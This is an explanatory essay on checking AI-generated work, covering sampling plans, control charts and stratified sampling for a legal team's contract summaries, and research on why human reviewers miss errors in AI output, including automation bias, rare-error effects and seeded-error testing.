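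Measuring an error rate requires checking a known set of outputs, including those nobody has complained about. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues did this for legal research tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools have changed since, and they did a different job from the legal team's agent.

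## Choosing how many outputs to check

A lawyer can check every important claim in one memo a week, but checking 400 contract summaries a month would take 100 hours. The legal team could check some of the summaries and use the results to judge the rest, but this doesn't protect a colleague who relies on an unchecked summary. If the AI makes a serious error in 5% of summaries and the team checks 60 of them, about 17 of the other 340 will still contain a serious error.

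The team should therefore check every item when even one missed error would be unacceptable, as with emails that might disclose another supplier's prices. It should also check every item for its largest contracts, given the costs above. For the rest, the team can check a sample to help decide whether full checking is worthwhile. With the same costs and a 70% catch rate, checking a summary saves $35 on average if the error rate is 5%, which is more than the $25 the check costs. At a 1% error rate, it saves only $7.

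*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives three reasons to sample: testing destroys the item, checking everything costs too much, or checking everything takes too long. The American military sampled bullets in the Second World War because testing every one would have left none to use. Reading a summary doesn't destroy it, so an office would sample only to save money or time.

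Sampling works much less well within a single document. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much a reader should trust a document after a partial check finds nothing wrong. Suppose half of all 40-claim memos are sound and the other half contain two false claims each. A lawyer who checks five random claims in an unsound memo has a 76% chance of missing both false ones, or (35 × 34)/(40 × 39). Finding no error therefore raises the probability that a memo is sound from 50% to only 57%, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76). It takes 20 checks without an error to reach 80% and 27 to reach 90%.

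Longer documents need more checks. To reach 80%, Bańka and Chudziak find that a reviewer must check 5 of 10 claims, but 40 of 80. They assume the reviewer catches every error in the claims checked, so real reviewers would need to check more. A lawyer who checks the most important claims first will do better than one who picks at random, but the result still supports going through the whole memo.

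### What a clean sample shows

Acceptance sampling means judging a batch by inspecting a random sample and applying a fixed rule. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors when every item has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

If that chance is p, one summary is free of serious errors with probability 1 − p, and n summaries are all free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For exactly k errors, the probability is

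P(k errors) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n summaries are wrong.

Suppose the team checks 60 summaries and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, and it would be lower still at higher error rates. The sample therefore supports the claim that the error rate is under 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is under 5%, because that probability also depends on how accurate the AI was likely to be before the check.

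If a sample of n items contains no errors, it supports a claim that the error rate is under 3/n. To support "under 1%", the team would need about 300 clean checks, which is most of a month's work. These calculations treat the summaries as part of an endless stream. If the claim concerns only this month's 400, the evidence is slightly stronger. If exactly 20 of those summaries had errors, a random sample of 60 would miss all 20 about 3.6% of the time.

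Reviewers also miss errors, which weakens the evidence. If they catch 70%, a true rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60 rises to 0.965⁶⁰, or about 12%. The team would need a sample of about 85 to bring that chance back below 5%. It therefore has to measure the catch rate, for example by planting known errors, before deciding how many summaries to check.

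### When to accept a batch

A team that insists on an error-free sample will often reject good work. It could instead allow one error. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan by the number of items to inspect and the maximum number of faulty items the sample can contain for the batch to be accepted. For the legal team, accepting a batch means using the remaining summaries unchecked, and rejecting it means checking them all.

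This table shows how often the team would accept a batch if its reviewers noticed every error in the sample:

| Sample | Accept if errors are | Accepts at a 1% error rate | Accepts at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 61% | 8% |
| 50 | 0 or 1 | 91% | 28% |
| 100 | 0, 1 or 2 | 92% | 12% |

The strict rule for 50 summaries rejects 39% of good batches, which wastes the lawyers' time. Statisticians call this the producer's risk, because in a factory the producer would lose a good batch. The lenient rule rejects only 9% of good batches, but it accepts 28% of bad ones. This is called the consumer's risk, because the people who use the product bear the harm. A sample of 100 makes both mistakes fairly rare, but checking it takes 25 hours instead of 12.5.

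The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. Wrongly rejecting a batch with a 1% error rate means spending $25 to save $7 on each of the other 350 summaries, a total loss of $6,300. Wrongly accepting a batch with a 5% error rate gives up a net saving of $10 per summary, or $3,500 in total. If good and bad batches are equally common, the lenient rule is cheaper. But if each escaped error cost $2,000, the loss would be $3,850 for a wrong rejection and $15,750 for a wrong acceptance, and the strict rule would be cheaper.

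Both rules are more lenient than they look when reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and the team allows one detected error, it would accept a batch with a 5% error rate 47% of the time.

The current international standard is the International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Its stated scope includes records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. A user chooses an acceptance quality limit, which is the highest average percentage of faulty items they consider acceptable, then looks up the sample size and acceptance rule in tables.

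The tables are meant for a series of batches, and ISO has rules for changing the amount of inspection as results come in. If quality falls, the inspector moves to tightened inspection or stops relying on samples. If quality stays high, the inspector can take smaller samples or, under a procedure added in the 2026 edition, skip some randomly chosen batches. Skipping seems risky for AI output because a supplier can replace the model between batches. The team might skip a month only if it knows the model, the instructions and the types of contract have stayed the same.

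NIST points out that acceptance sampling is meant to decide whether a batch is acceptable, not to estimate its quality. An estimate needs a margin of error. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) describes two students who checked an AI's labels on randomly selected parts of investment research reports. The accuracy was 73% on the 198 parts they could assess. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 67% to 79%.

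### Control charts

The legal team also needs to know whether the AI is getting worse. The number of errors found each week will vary even if the AI's error rate stays the same. If that rate is 5%, a weekly sample of 50 outputs will contain no errors in about 8% of weeks and five or more in about 10%. A manager who investigates every bad week will waste a lot of time looking for causes that don't exist.

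Walter Shewhart developed the control chart in 1924 to separate ordinary variation from real changes. ISO's *Control charts* (2023) calls the sources of ordinary variation "chance causes" and identifiable sources of change "assignable causes". An assignable cause might be a broken tool in a factory, or a new model or a deleted instruction for the legal team.

The team plots the share of sampled summaries with an error each week. It draws a centre line at the usual rate, p̄, and limits three standard deviations above and below it:

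p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

With a usual error rate of 5% and 50 summaries checked a week, the standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points and the upper limit is just over 14%. Seven errors (14%) are within the limit, so eight or more signal a change. If the error rate hasn't changed, a week with eight or more errors will still occur about once every six years.

A chart with so few false alarms is slow to detect a real increase in errors. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the chance of finding eight or more errors in a given week is 12%, so the chart takes about eight weeks on average to signal. One time in eight, it takes more than 16 weeks. The team produces about 92 summaries a week, so the AI would make nearly 40 extra errors during an average delay.

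The team could check more summaries, or combine evidence from several weeks using a cumulative sum (cusum) chart. Each week, the team adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts four, but never lets the total fall below zero. A total of five or more signals a change. Starting from zero, weeks with six, five and six errors would take the total to two, three and five, so the chart would signal in the third week even though no week reached eight errors.

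| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a week, signal at 8 errors | 6 years | 8.2 weeks |
| 100 a week, signal at 12 errors | 4.5 years | 3.4 weeks |
| 50 a week, running total | 7.7 years | 5.1 weeks |

The running total detects a change faster than the ordinary chart and gives fewer false alarms, without any more checks. This fits the guidance in *XCHART Statement*, by the statistical software company SAS, that cusum charts are better at detecting shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. Here, a doubling of the error rate is a shift of 1.6 standard deviations. An ordinary chart can still respond quickly to a very large increase in errors. If the error rate jumped to 30%, a sample of 50 would almost certainly contain at least eight errors in the first week.

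Another option is a warning limit at two standard deviations, which here means six errors. ISO says some users respond to a warning by immediately taking another sample of the same size. If the error rate had doubled, the team would get a warning in 38% of weeks, compared with 4% if nothing had changed.

ISO recommends collecting about 25 samples before setting a control chart's limits. At one sample a week, that takes almost six months, and the supplier may change the model in that time. The team could collect its first samples faster by checking old summaries from the current version.

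The chart shows the errors that reviewers find, so it depends on the reviewers as well as the AI. If the AI's error rate doubles while the reviewers' catch rate halves, the line stays flat. ISO warns that an unusually low result may come from laxer inspection instead of better work. In this example the lower limit is zero, so even a week in which reviewers found no errors would not be flagged as unusually low.

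If a process goes out of control and produces faulty items, ISO's normal response is to inspect everything until someone has fixed the cause. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests similar responses for AI systems, such as human review, a fallback, or suspending the faulty feature. The legal team might check every new summary and go back over those made since the last normal sample.

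### Hard cases and mixed batches

These calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely in every item. Reynolds, a statistician at Virginia Tech, calls this the usual assumption behind the binomial model. Xie argues that a language model's outputs are better treated as a connected series, because users react to earlier answers and because the model's documents and tools change. Xie does not test this with an experiment, but a simple example shows why the assumption matters.

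Suppose 40 of the 400 contracts have amendments, and the AI makes serious errors in its summaries of 16 of those and 4 of the other 360. The overall rate of serious errors is 5%, but it is 40% for amended contracts and about 1% for the rest. A random sample still gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but that estimate greatly understates the risk to a manager who relies on a summary of an amended contract.

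The mixture can also cause false alarms. If 40% of one week's contracts have amendments, a sample of 50 will contain about eight errors on average. That is enough to signal a change on the ordinary chart, even though the AI's ability is the same and only the work it was given has changed.

The remedy is stratified sampling, which divides the work into groups and samples each one separately. A simple random sample of 60 would include about six amended contracts and three errors. If the team instead checked all 40 amended contracts and 20 of the others, it would see about 16 summaries with errors for the same effort. It can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by that group's share of the batch. If it found 16 errors in the 40 and none in the 20, its estimate would be 10% × 40% + 90% × 0%, or 4%, whereas dividing 16 by 60 would give 27%. But 20 summaries without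 errors support only the claim that the error rate among ordinary contracts is under 14%, so the team may want to check more of those over the following months.

A single accuracy rate can also mislead when people check information that AI has extracted from documents. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, therefore recommend examining each field separately. In one test, four reviewers checked the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years that two language models had taken from 30 car recall notices, and rated 98.6% of the results fully correct. In another, researchers checked AI-written records of their own papers. They rated every summary correct or mostly correct, but gave those ratings to only 43% of the entries for the type of data used in the 14 reliability engineering papers.

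The recall test also shows how clustering can make a sample look larger than it is. Its 720 ratings came from four people who each rated the same 180 extracted entries, all from 30 notices. A confusing notice could cause several wrong entries, and all four reviewers could mark down each of them. Similarly, if the legal team checks 13 items in each of 60 summaries, it can't treat the 780 results as independent tests.

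A large sample can also contain very few of the cases that matter most. For *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, an AI decided which papers to include. A human reviewer who didn't know the AI's decisions checked a random sample of 322 titles and abstracts and thought 53 belonged in the review. The review reports that the AI had wrongly excluded two of those 53, or 3.8%. Because this estimate is based on only 53 papers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 13%.

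*Accelerating Discovery* (2025) used a common formula to set a sample size of 368 from 8,482 possible sources for another literature review. The formula gives a margin of error of five percentage points when the true proportion is near 50%. But the AI voted to include only 11 of the 368. A sample large enough to describe the whole collection may therefore provide little information about the few sources that end up in the review.

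Errors also differ in severity. A missing liability limit is worse than a misspelled supplier name, though either may make a summary "wrong". The team could accept a batch with several minor errors in the sample but reject it for one serious error. It could also sample contracts in proportion to their value, so that a $1 million contract is ten times as likely to be checked as a $100,000 one. In 1942 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of acceptance sampling, similarly favoured more inspection for more important characteristics and less when earlier inspections had found good quality, according to NIST.

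ISO tells users to apply its sampling rules separately to each producer or production process. The legal team already keeps separate error rates for different types of contract, and it should probably treat summaries from two models separately too. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through the month, the team has two batches, and finding no errors in 60 checks of the first batch is weak evidence about the second.

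The team should sample more after any change to the model, the instructions or the incoming documents, without waiting for the results to get worse. It might check the first 85 summaries from a new version before going back to smaller samples. These checks are in addition to tests on old tasks. Megahed and colleagues also recommend recording which model produced each result, so the team can separate the batches later.

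*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many AI outputs people should check, and proposes using AI ratings to get more information from a limited number of human ones. For example, an AI could rate 400 summaries and lawyers could rate 60 of them. The team would then use the differences between the AI's and the lawyers' ratings of those 60 to correct the AI's average. If the AI's ratings explained half of the variation in the lawyers' ratings, the 60 human checks would give an estimate about as precise as 104 human checks without the AI. The correction still depends on the lawyers rating those 60 correctly.

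### Scanning every record in an audit

Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of a company's transactions because they could not examine them all. Software can now scan every accounting entry for unusual amounts, dates, descriptions or combinations of accounts, and some firms use machine learning to rank the entries by risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of American public companies, amended its standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis, including how auditors investigate the items that analysis flags.

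Using software to examine every record removes the risk that a random sample will miss the strange entries. But the software checks only for patterns it can recognise, and people still have to decide what the results mean.

Suppose a company has one million entries, of which 200 are seriously wrong. The software flags 80% of the wrong entries and 1% of the correct ones. Auditors then receive 10,158 flags, of which 160, or about one in 63, point to real errors. Investigating them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

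The auditors could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more errors. They could also investigate the largest flagged entries and a random sample of the others. Either choice brings back some of the uncertainty that scanning everything was supposed to remove. People should therefore check how the software's threshold was chosen, especially if someone raised it because there were too many flags.

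Auditors also need to check some entries that the software did not flag. In this example, 40 wrong entries remain among nearly 990,000, or about one in 25,000. A random sample of 60 would almost certainly find none. Auditors would need to check about 71,000 unflagged entries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small sample can expose a major failure, such as software that ignores a whole subsidiary, but it can't rule out rare errors. Planting known errors in a test copy of the accounts would measure how many the software misses more efficiently.

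Before any of this, auditors have to confirm that the file is complete. They can compare its totals with the company's ledger and check that no months or accounts are missing. They also have to compare records with outside evidence by looking for the delivery record, contacting the supplier or visiting the warehouse. A false invoice can have a normal amount, date and description, so scanning the accounts may not reveal that the supplier never delivered anything.

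The legal team can combine scanning and sampling in the same way. Software could scan all 400 summaries for missing items and impossible dates, and lawyers could check every summary it flagged and a random sample of the others. The lawyers would need to open the contracts for that sample, since a summary that omits an amendment can look normal on its own.

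## Why reviewers miss errors and what raises the catch rate

The legal team's sampling plans assume that reviewers catch 70% of errors. The true figure could be much lower, even for careful lawyers, because people regularly miss errors they would recognise at once if someone pointed to them. Psychologists found most of the reasons by studying people who watched radar screens, searched X-ray images or flew simulators, and only some of their findings have been clearly confirmed in people who check AI drafts.

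### Fading attention

In the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

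Reading a contract differs greatly from watching a dial. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched up to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed some signals throughout. But in another experiment, the decline started sooner when people watched three displays instead of one. A lawyer absorbed in an unusual memo may therefore lose little accuracy in the first half hour, while one comparing the fortieth renewal date with the fortieth renewal clause is doing a task closer to the one Mackworth gave his volunteers.

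### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. The best-known experiments, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, used simulated baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in these experiments missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Other studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

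One explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell errors from correct work (sensitivity) from how suspicious something must look before the person reports it (the threshold). Suppose a reviewer gives each summary a mental suspicion score, and wrong summaries score two standard deviations higher on average than correct ones. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the reviewer misses 16% of the wrong summaries and flags 16% of the correct ones. If errors become rare and the reviewer raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%, even though the reviewer's sensitivity hasn't changed.

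Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one shifted substantially (Hedges' g of 1.80, where 0.8 counts as large), but their sensitivity, or ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results.

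Mind wandering may also explain much of why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to daydream, so it is less certain that mind wandering causes misses than that rarity does.

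If the same thing happens with AI drafts, better AI will lower the catch rate by making errors rarer. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% of the 400 monthly summaries, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The number of missed errors still falls, from 8 a month to about 3, but a manager who assumed that the catch rate was still 80% would expect fewer than 2.

### Trust in the machine

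Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, summarised in Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation*. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a lawyer overlooks a risky clause that the AI did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when the lawyer accepts an incorrect end date from the AI even though the contract is open on the desk. Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss complacency, in which people stop checking a system that has usually been right. They found both automation bias and complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training alone does not remove them.

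The classic evidence comes from flight simulators. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* gives error rates of around 55% for professional pilots who had the information they needed to catch the automated system's mistake. That figure is second-hand and lacks a comparison with pilots working without the system. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid on a simulated flight task. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it monitored the instruments better.

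A newer experiment measured the effect in radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 of them 50 mammograms, along with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports how often the radiologists rated the images correctly:

| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
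|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The AI was fictitious, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they think is from an AI, not how often a real tool would mislead them.

Part of the effect may be anchoring, in which people start from a number or answer they have just seen and adjust it too little. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel was obviously irrelevant.

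An AI's draft is far more relevant to the reviewer's task than a number from a spun wheel, so it is probably harder to ignore. A lawyer who starts from the draft may correct its sentences without asking whether it should have covered something else. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, says that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

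Good writing might also make a draft seem more accurate than it is. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when the colour of the text made it easy to read. But legibility is a different kind of fluency from an AI's confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such prose worsens automation bias, but found no studies that tested this directly.

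### The recruiters who relaxed

If people stop checking tools that seem reliable, a weaker tool might keep them more attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. He had built the applications from an international survey that also tested respondents' mathematics skills, so he knew the right answers.

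He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. He told them how accurate their AI was. They earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more without it:

| AI's accuracy | Followed its advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
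|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The weaker AI clearly kept recruiters more attentive. They spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with the 85% AI, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI also made better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that included the recruiter's confidence. They scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p of about 0.05).

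Rough estimates derived from the statistically adjusted averages in the table suggest why extra attention achieved so little. Recruiters with the 85% AI overruled about half of its mistakes and a fifth of its correct recommendations. Those with the 75% AI overruled nearly all of its mistakes, but also almost a third of its correct recommendations. A reviewer can therefore raise the catch rate and lose much of the benefit through false alarms.

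The experiment is a poor argument for buying worse AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself, so the recruiters' changes made its decisions worse. He also notes that the instructions contained warmer praise for the better AI, so the recruiters may have relaxed because of the praise rather than the accuracy figure.

### Trials with today's professionals

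The best evidence on language models is medical. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use a language model's advice. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers put deliberate errors into ChatGPT-4o's advice on some of one group's cases and none of the other's. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement by the Saudi university KAUST of a talk about this research.

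Some of that loss could come from not getting good advice, but wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The KAUST announcement also mentions an earlier trial in which training doctors to use AI raised their accuracy by 27.5 points. Training can evidently be very useful and still leave doctors vulnerable to mistakes that AI states confidently.

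Everyday practice may be less worrying than these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This result is weaker evidence about whether they would have noticed a mistake in an assessment.

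People can also catch most errors under good conditions. *For the record* cites a study in which human review of notes made by speech-recognition software cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review was easier there because errors were common and a doctor who has just seen a patient knows what the note should contain. A lawyer checking a summary of an unfamiliar contract has neither advantage.

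The largest experiment in software, run by Anthropic, found that testers refused a dangerous command less often when it came late in a session. Fading attention, the rarity of dangerous commands and growing trust in the agent could each explain the drop. The evidence from law is more limited, mostly court cases that record what lawyers missed but not why.

| Reason for missing errors | Evidence from older settings | Evidence from people checking AI output |
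|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Strong for simple displays | Suggestive, from the coding experiment |
| Rare errors | Strong for searching images | Mostly inferred |
| Automation bias | Strong | Shown in randomised trials with doctors |
| Anchoring | Strong | Probably contributes to the medical results |
| Fluent text | Modest | Plausible but largely untested |

Trials tend to contain far more errors than ordinary work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for example, doctors judged six written cases, and the AI's advice contained deliberate errors in three. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of document review, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors at work than in these trials.

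### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

A team can measure its own catch rate by planting errors, as airports routinely do. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* describes software that adds pictures of guns, knives and explosives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. In the American system, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

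Suppose the legal team checks all 400 summaries one month, and a colleague who isn't reviewing them plants 20 seeded errors. The reviewers catch 14 of the 20 and also find 21 real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, their catch rate is 14/20, or 70%, and

real errors present = real errors found ÷ catch rate = 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30

About 9 real errors therefore escaped.

This estimate is rough because 20 seeded errors is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 48% to 86%. If the true rate was 86%, there were about 24 real errors and reviewers missed 3. If it was 48%, there were about 44 real errors and they missed 23. The team would need about 80 seeded errors, or four months' worth, to narrow the interval to about ten points either side.

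#### Making seeded errors realistic

The calculation fails if seeded errors are easier to find than real ones. Suppose ten of the 20 seeded errors were wrong dates, of which the reviewers caught nine, and ten were missing clauses, of which they caught five. If the 21 real errors they found were 9 wrong dates and 12 missing clauses, then about 10 wrong dates and 24 missing clauses were present, and about 13 errors escaped. Someone who had seeded only wrong dates would have estimated the catch rate at 90% and thought that only two or three errors had escaped.

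Reviewers may recognize errors planted to test them as fakes. Airports have a similar problem with the fake threats they project onto X-ray images of baggage to test screeners. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?*, found that people perceived two-thirds of the projected images as realistic. The rest could teach screeners to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. In a contract summary, a changed date that no longer matches the quotation beside it would also reveal the test. The best planted errors are probably copies of mistakes the AI made in earlier months.

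Seeding can raise the catch rate as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms. But when people searched for two kinds of target, they improved mainly on the kind that the extra displays usually contained. Planting wrong dates may therefore do little to help lawyers notice missing clauses.

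The study used simple letters, and its extra displays raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. An office would plant far fewer errors. The title of another study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening*, gives a less encouraging result. Measuring the catch rate is therefore a better reason to plant errors than trying to raise it.

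Caruso and colleagues found that the effect of rarity was larger in studies that gave feedback after every search. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which could make people expect even fewer targets. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback when someone misses a planted target. The legal team can promptly tell reviewers about each seeded error they missed, without congratulating them on every clean summary.

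#### Protecting clients and staff

With a 70% catch rate, six of the 20 seeded errors will get past the reviewers. If a manager relies on any of them, the test will have caused the harm it was meant to prevent. The safest method is to plant errors only in copies of the summaries. Reviewers correct the copies, and software transfers their corrections of real errors to the originals. The person who planted the errors should still account for all 20 before anyone releases the summaries. For an agent that sends emails, the team should use a test account.

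Planting errors in the weekly memo makes less sense, because one memo holds too few errors to measure anything and a planted assumption could distort a day's work. Old memos with known mistakes would make a better exercise.

Individual scores are much less reliable than the team's. If four lawyers share the 20 seeded errors equally, each sees five a month. A lawyer who catches 70% of errors on average will catch two or fewer of those five about one month in six, so a manager who reprimanded everyone with a score that low would often be reprimanding people for bad luck. Some lawyers may also get harder contracts. The team should tell staff that it plants errors, pool the results over several months, and use them first to look for problems with the work itself, such as a catch rate that falls late in the day.

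### Which remedies work

Simple remedies have mostly failed in visual search experiments. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues add that showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help either. A ten-minute minimum for reviewing a summary would therefore probably achieve little, since people can spend ten minutes on a document without looking for the right thing.

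#### Judging first

Better evidence supports having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI recommendations and explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the recommendation. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations, but participants disliked the most effective ones more than the others.

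The method addresses anchoring but takes time. A lawyer who summarised the whole contract first would lose the benefit of the AI. Before opening the summary, the lawyer could instead find only the last date for giving notice, which might take two minutes per contract, or about 13 hours a month for 400 contracts. The team could do that for its largest contracts and, for each memo, keep the outline the lawyer writes in advance.

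#### Sources instead of explanations

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. Explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. A source document, such as a contract, gives the reviewer independent evidence, which an explanation from the same system does not.

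This favours placing the relevant clause beside each item in a summary, though reviewers may still not read it. In Microsoft's study of people checking an agent, an interface that linked requirements to evidence saved time, but people didn't catch more wrong answers. The team should test the layout on its own reviewers with seeded errors.

#### Checklists

A checklist takes little effort to use, and it makes reviewers look for each item whether or not they expect to find it. People in search experiments are better at finding targets they expect, so a checklist should help with rare problems such as a missing liability limit. But this is an inference from searches for letters and weapons, and a checklist could also draw attention away from problems that aren't on it. The 13 required items in each summary already serve as a checklist. Reviewers could finish by asking what else in the contract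 would surprise the manager.

#### Shorter sessions and rotation

Mackworth found that shorter working periods, breaks and feedback improved detection, according to Noyes's history of this research. The evidence is strong for monotonous watching and weaker for reading, but these changes are very easy to make. If four lawyers share the 100 hours of checking, each has a little over an hour a day, which they can split into two sessions of about 35 minutes.

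Rotating people between checking and other work provides a similar break. It could also keep reviewers from getting used to one kind of contract, though there is little direct evidence for that. But reviewers who move too often never learn what a normal lease looks like.

#### Payment for errors found

Money can change what people look for. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, though how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy, but those using the AI that was 85% accurate still spent little time on each application.

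Suppose the team pays reviewers $20 for each serious error that a second person confirms. At 21 errors a month, the bonus costs $420. If an escaped error costs $1,000, the bonus pays for itself when it leads reviewers to catch one more error every two months. But it rewards people for reporting trivial faults as serious, and pays them more when the AI gets worse. A bonus based on seeded errors, with a deduction for false alarms, avoids some of these problems, though individual scores would be noisy here too.

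Of these remedies, judging first has the best support for work with AI, and shorter sessions are the easiest to adopt. Nobody has measured how either affects the catch rate of lawyers reading contract summaries, so the team would have to test them by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers catch with and without each change.

### Workload and fatigue

Even good review methods fail if reviewers have too much to read. In Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, members of an industry panel in New Zealand describe colleagues who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in half an hour and pass it to an expert, who needs hours to correct it. Tate and Yang say that the person drafting a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed this. Some reviewers cope by letting problems through. These are anecdotes, and the percentages are impressions,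 but reviewers will struggle to keep up if reports take half an hour to produce and hours to correct.

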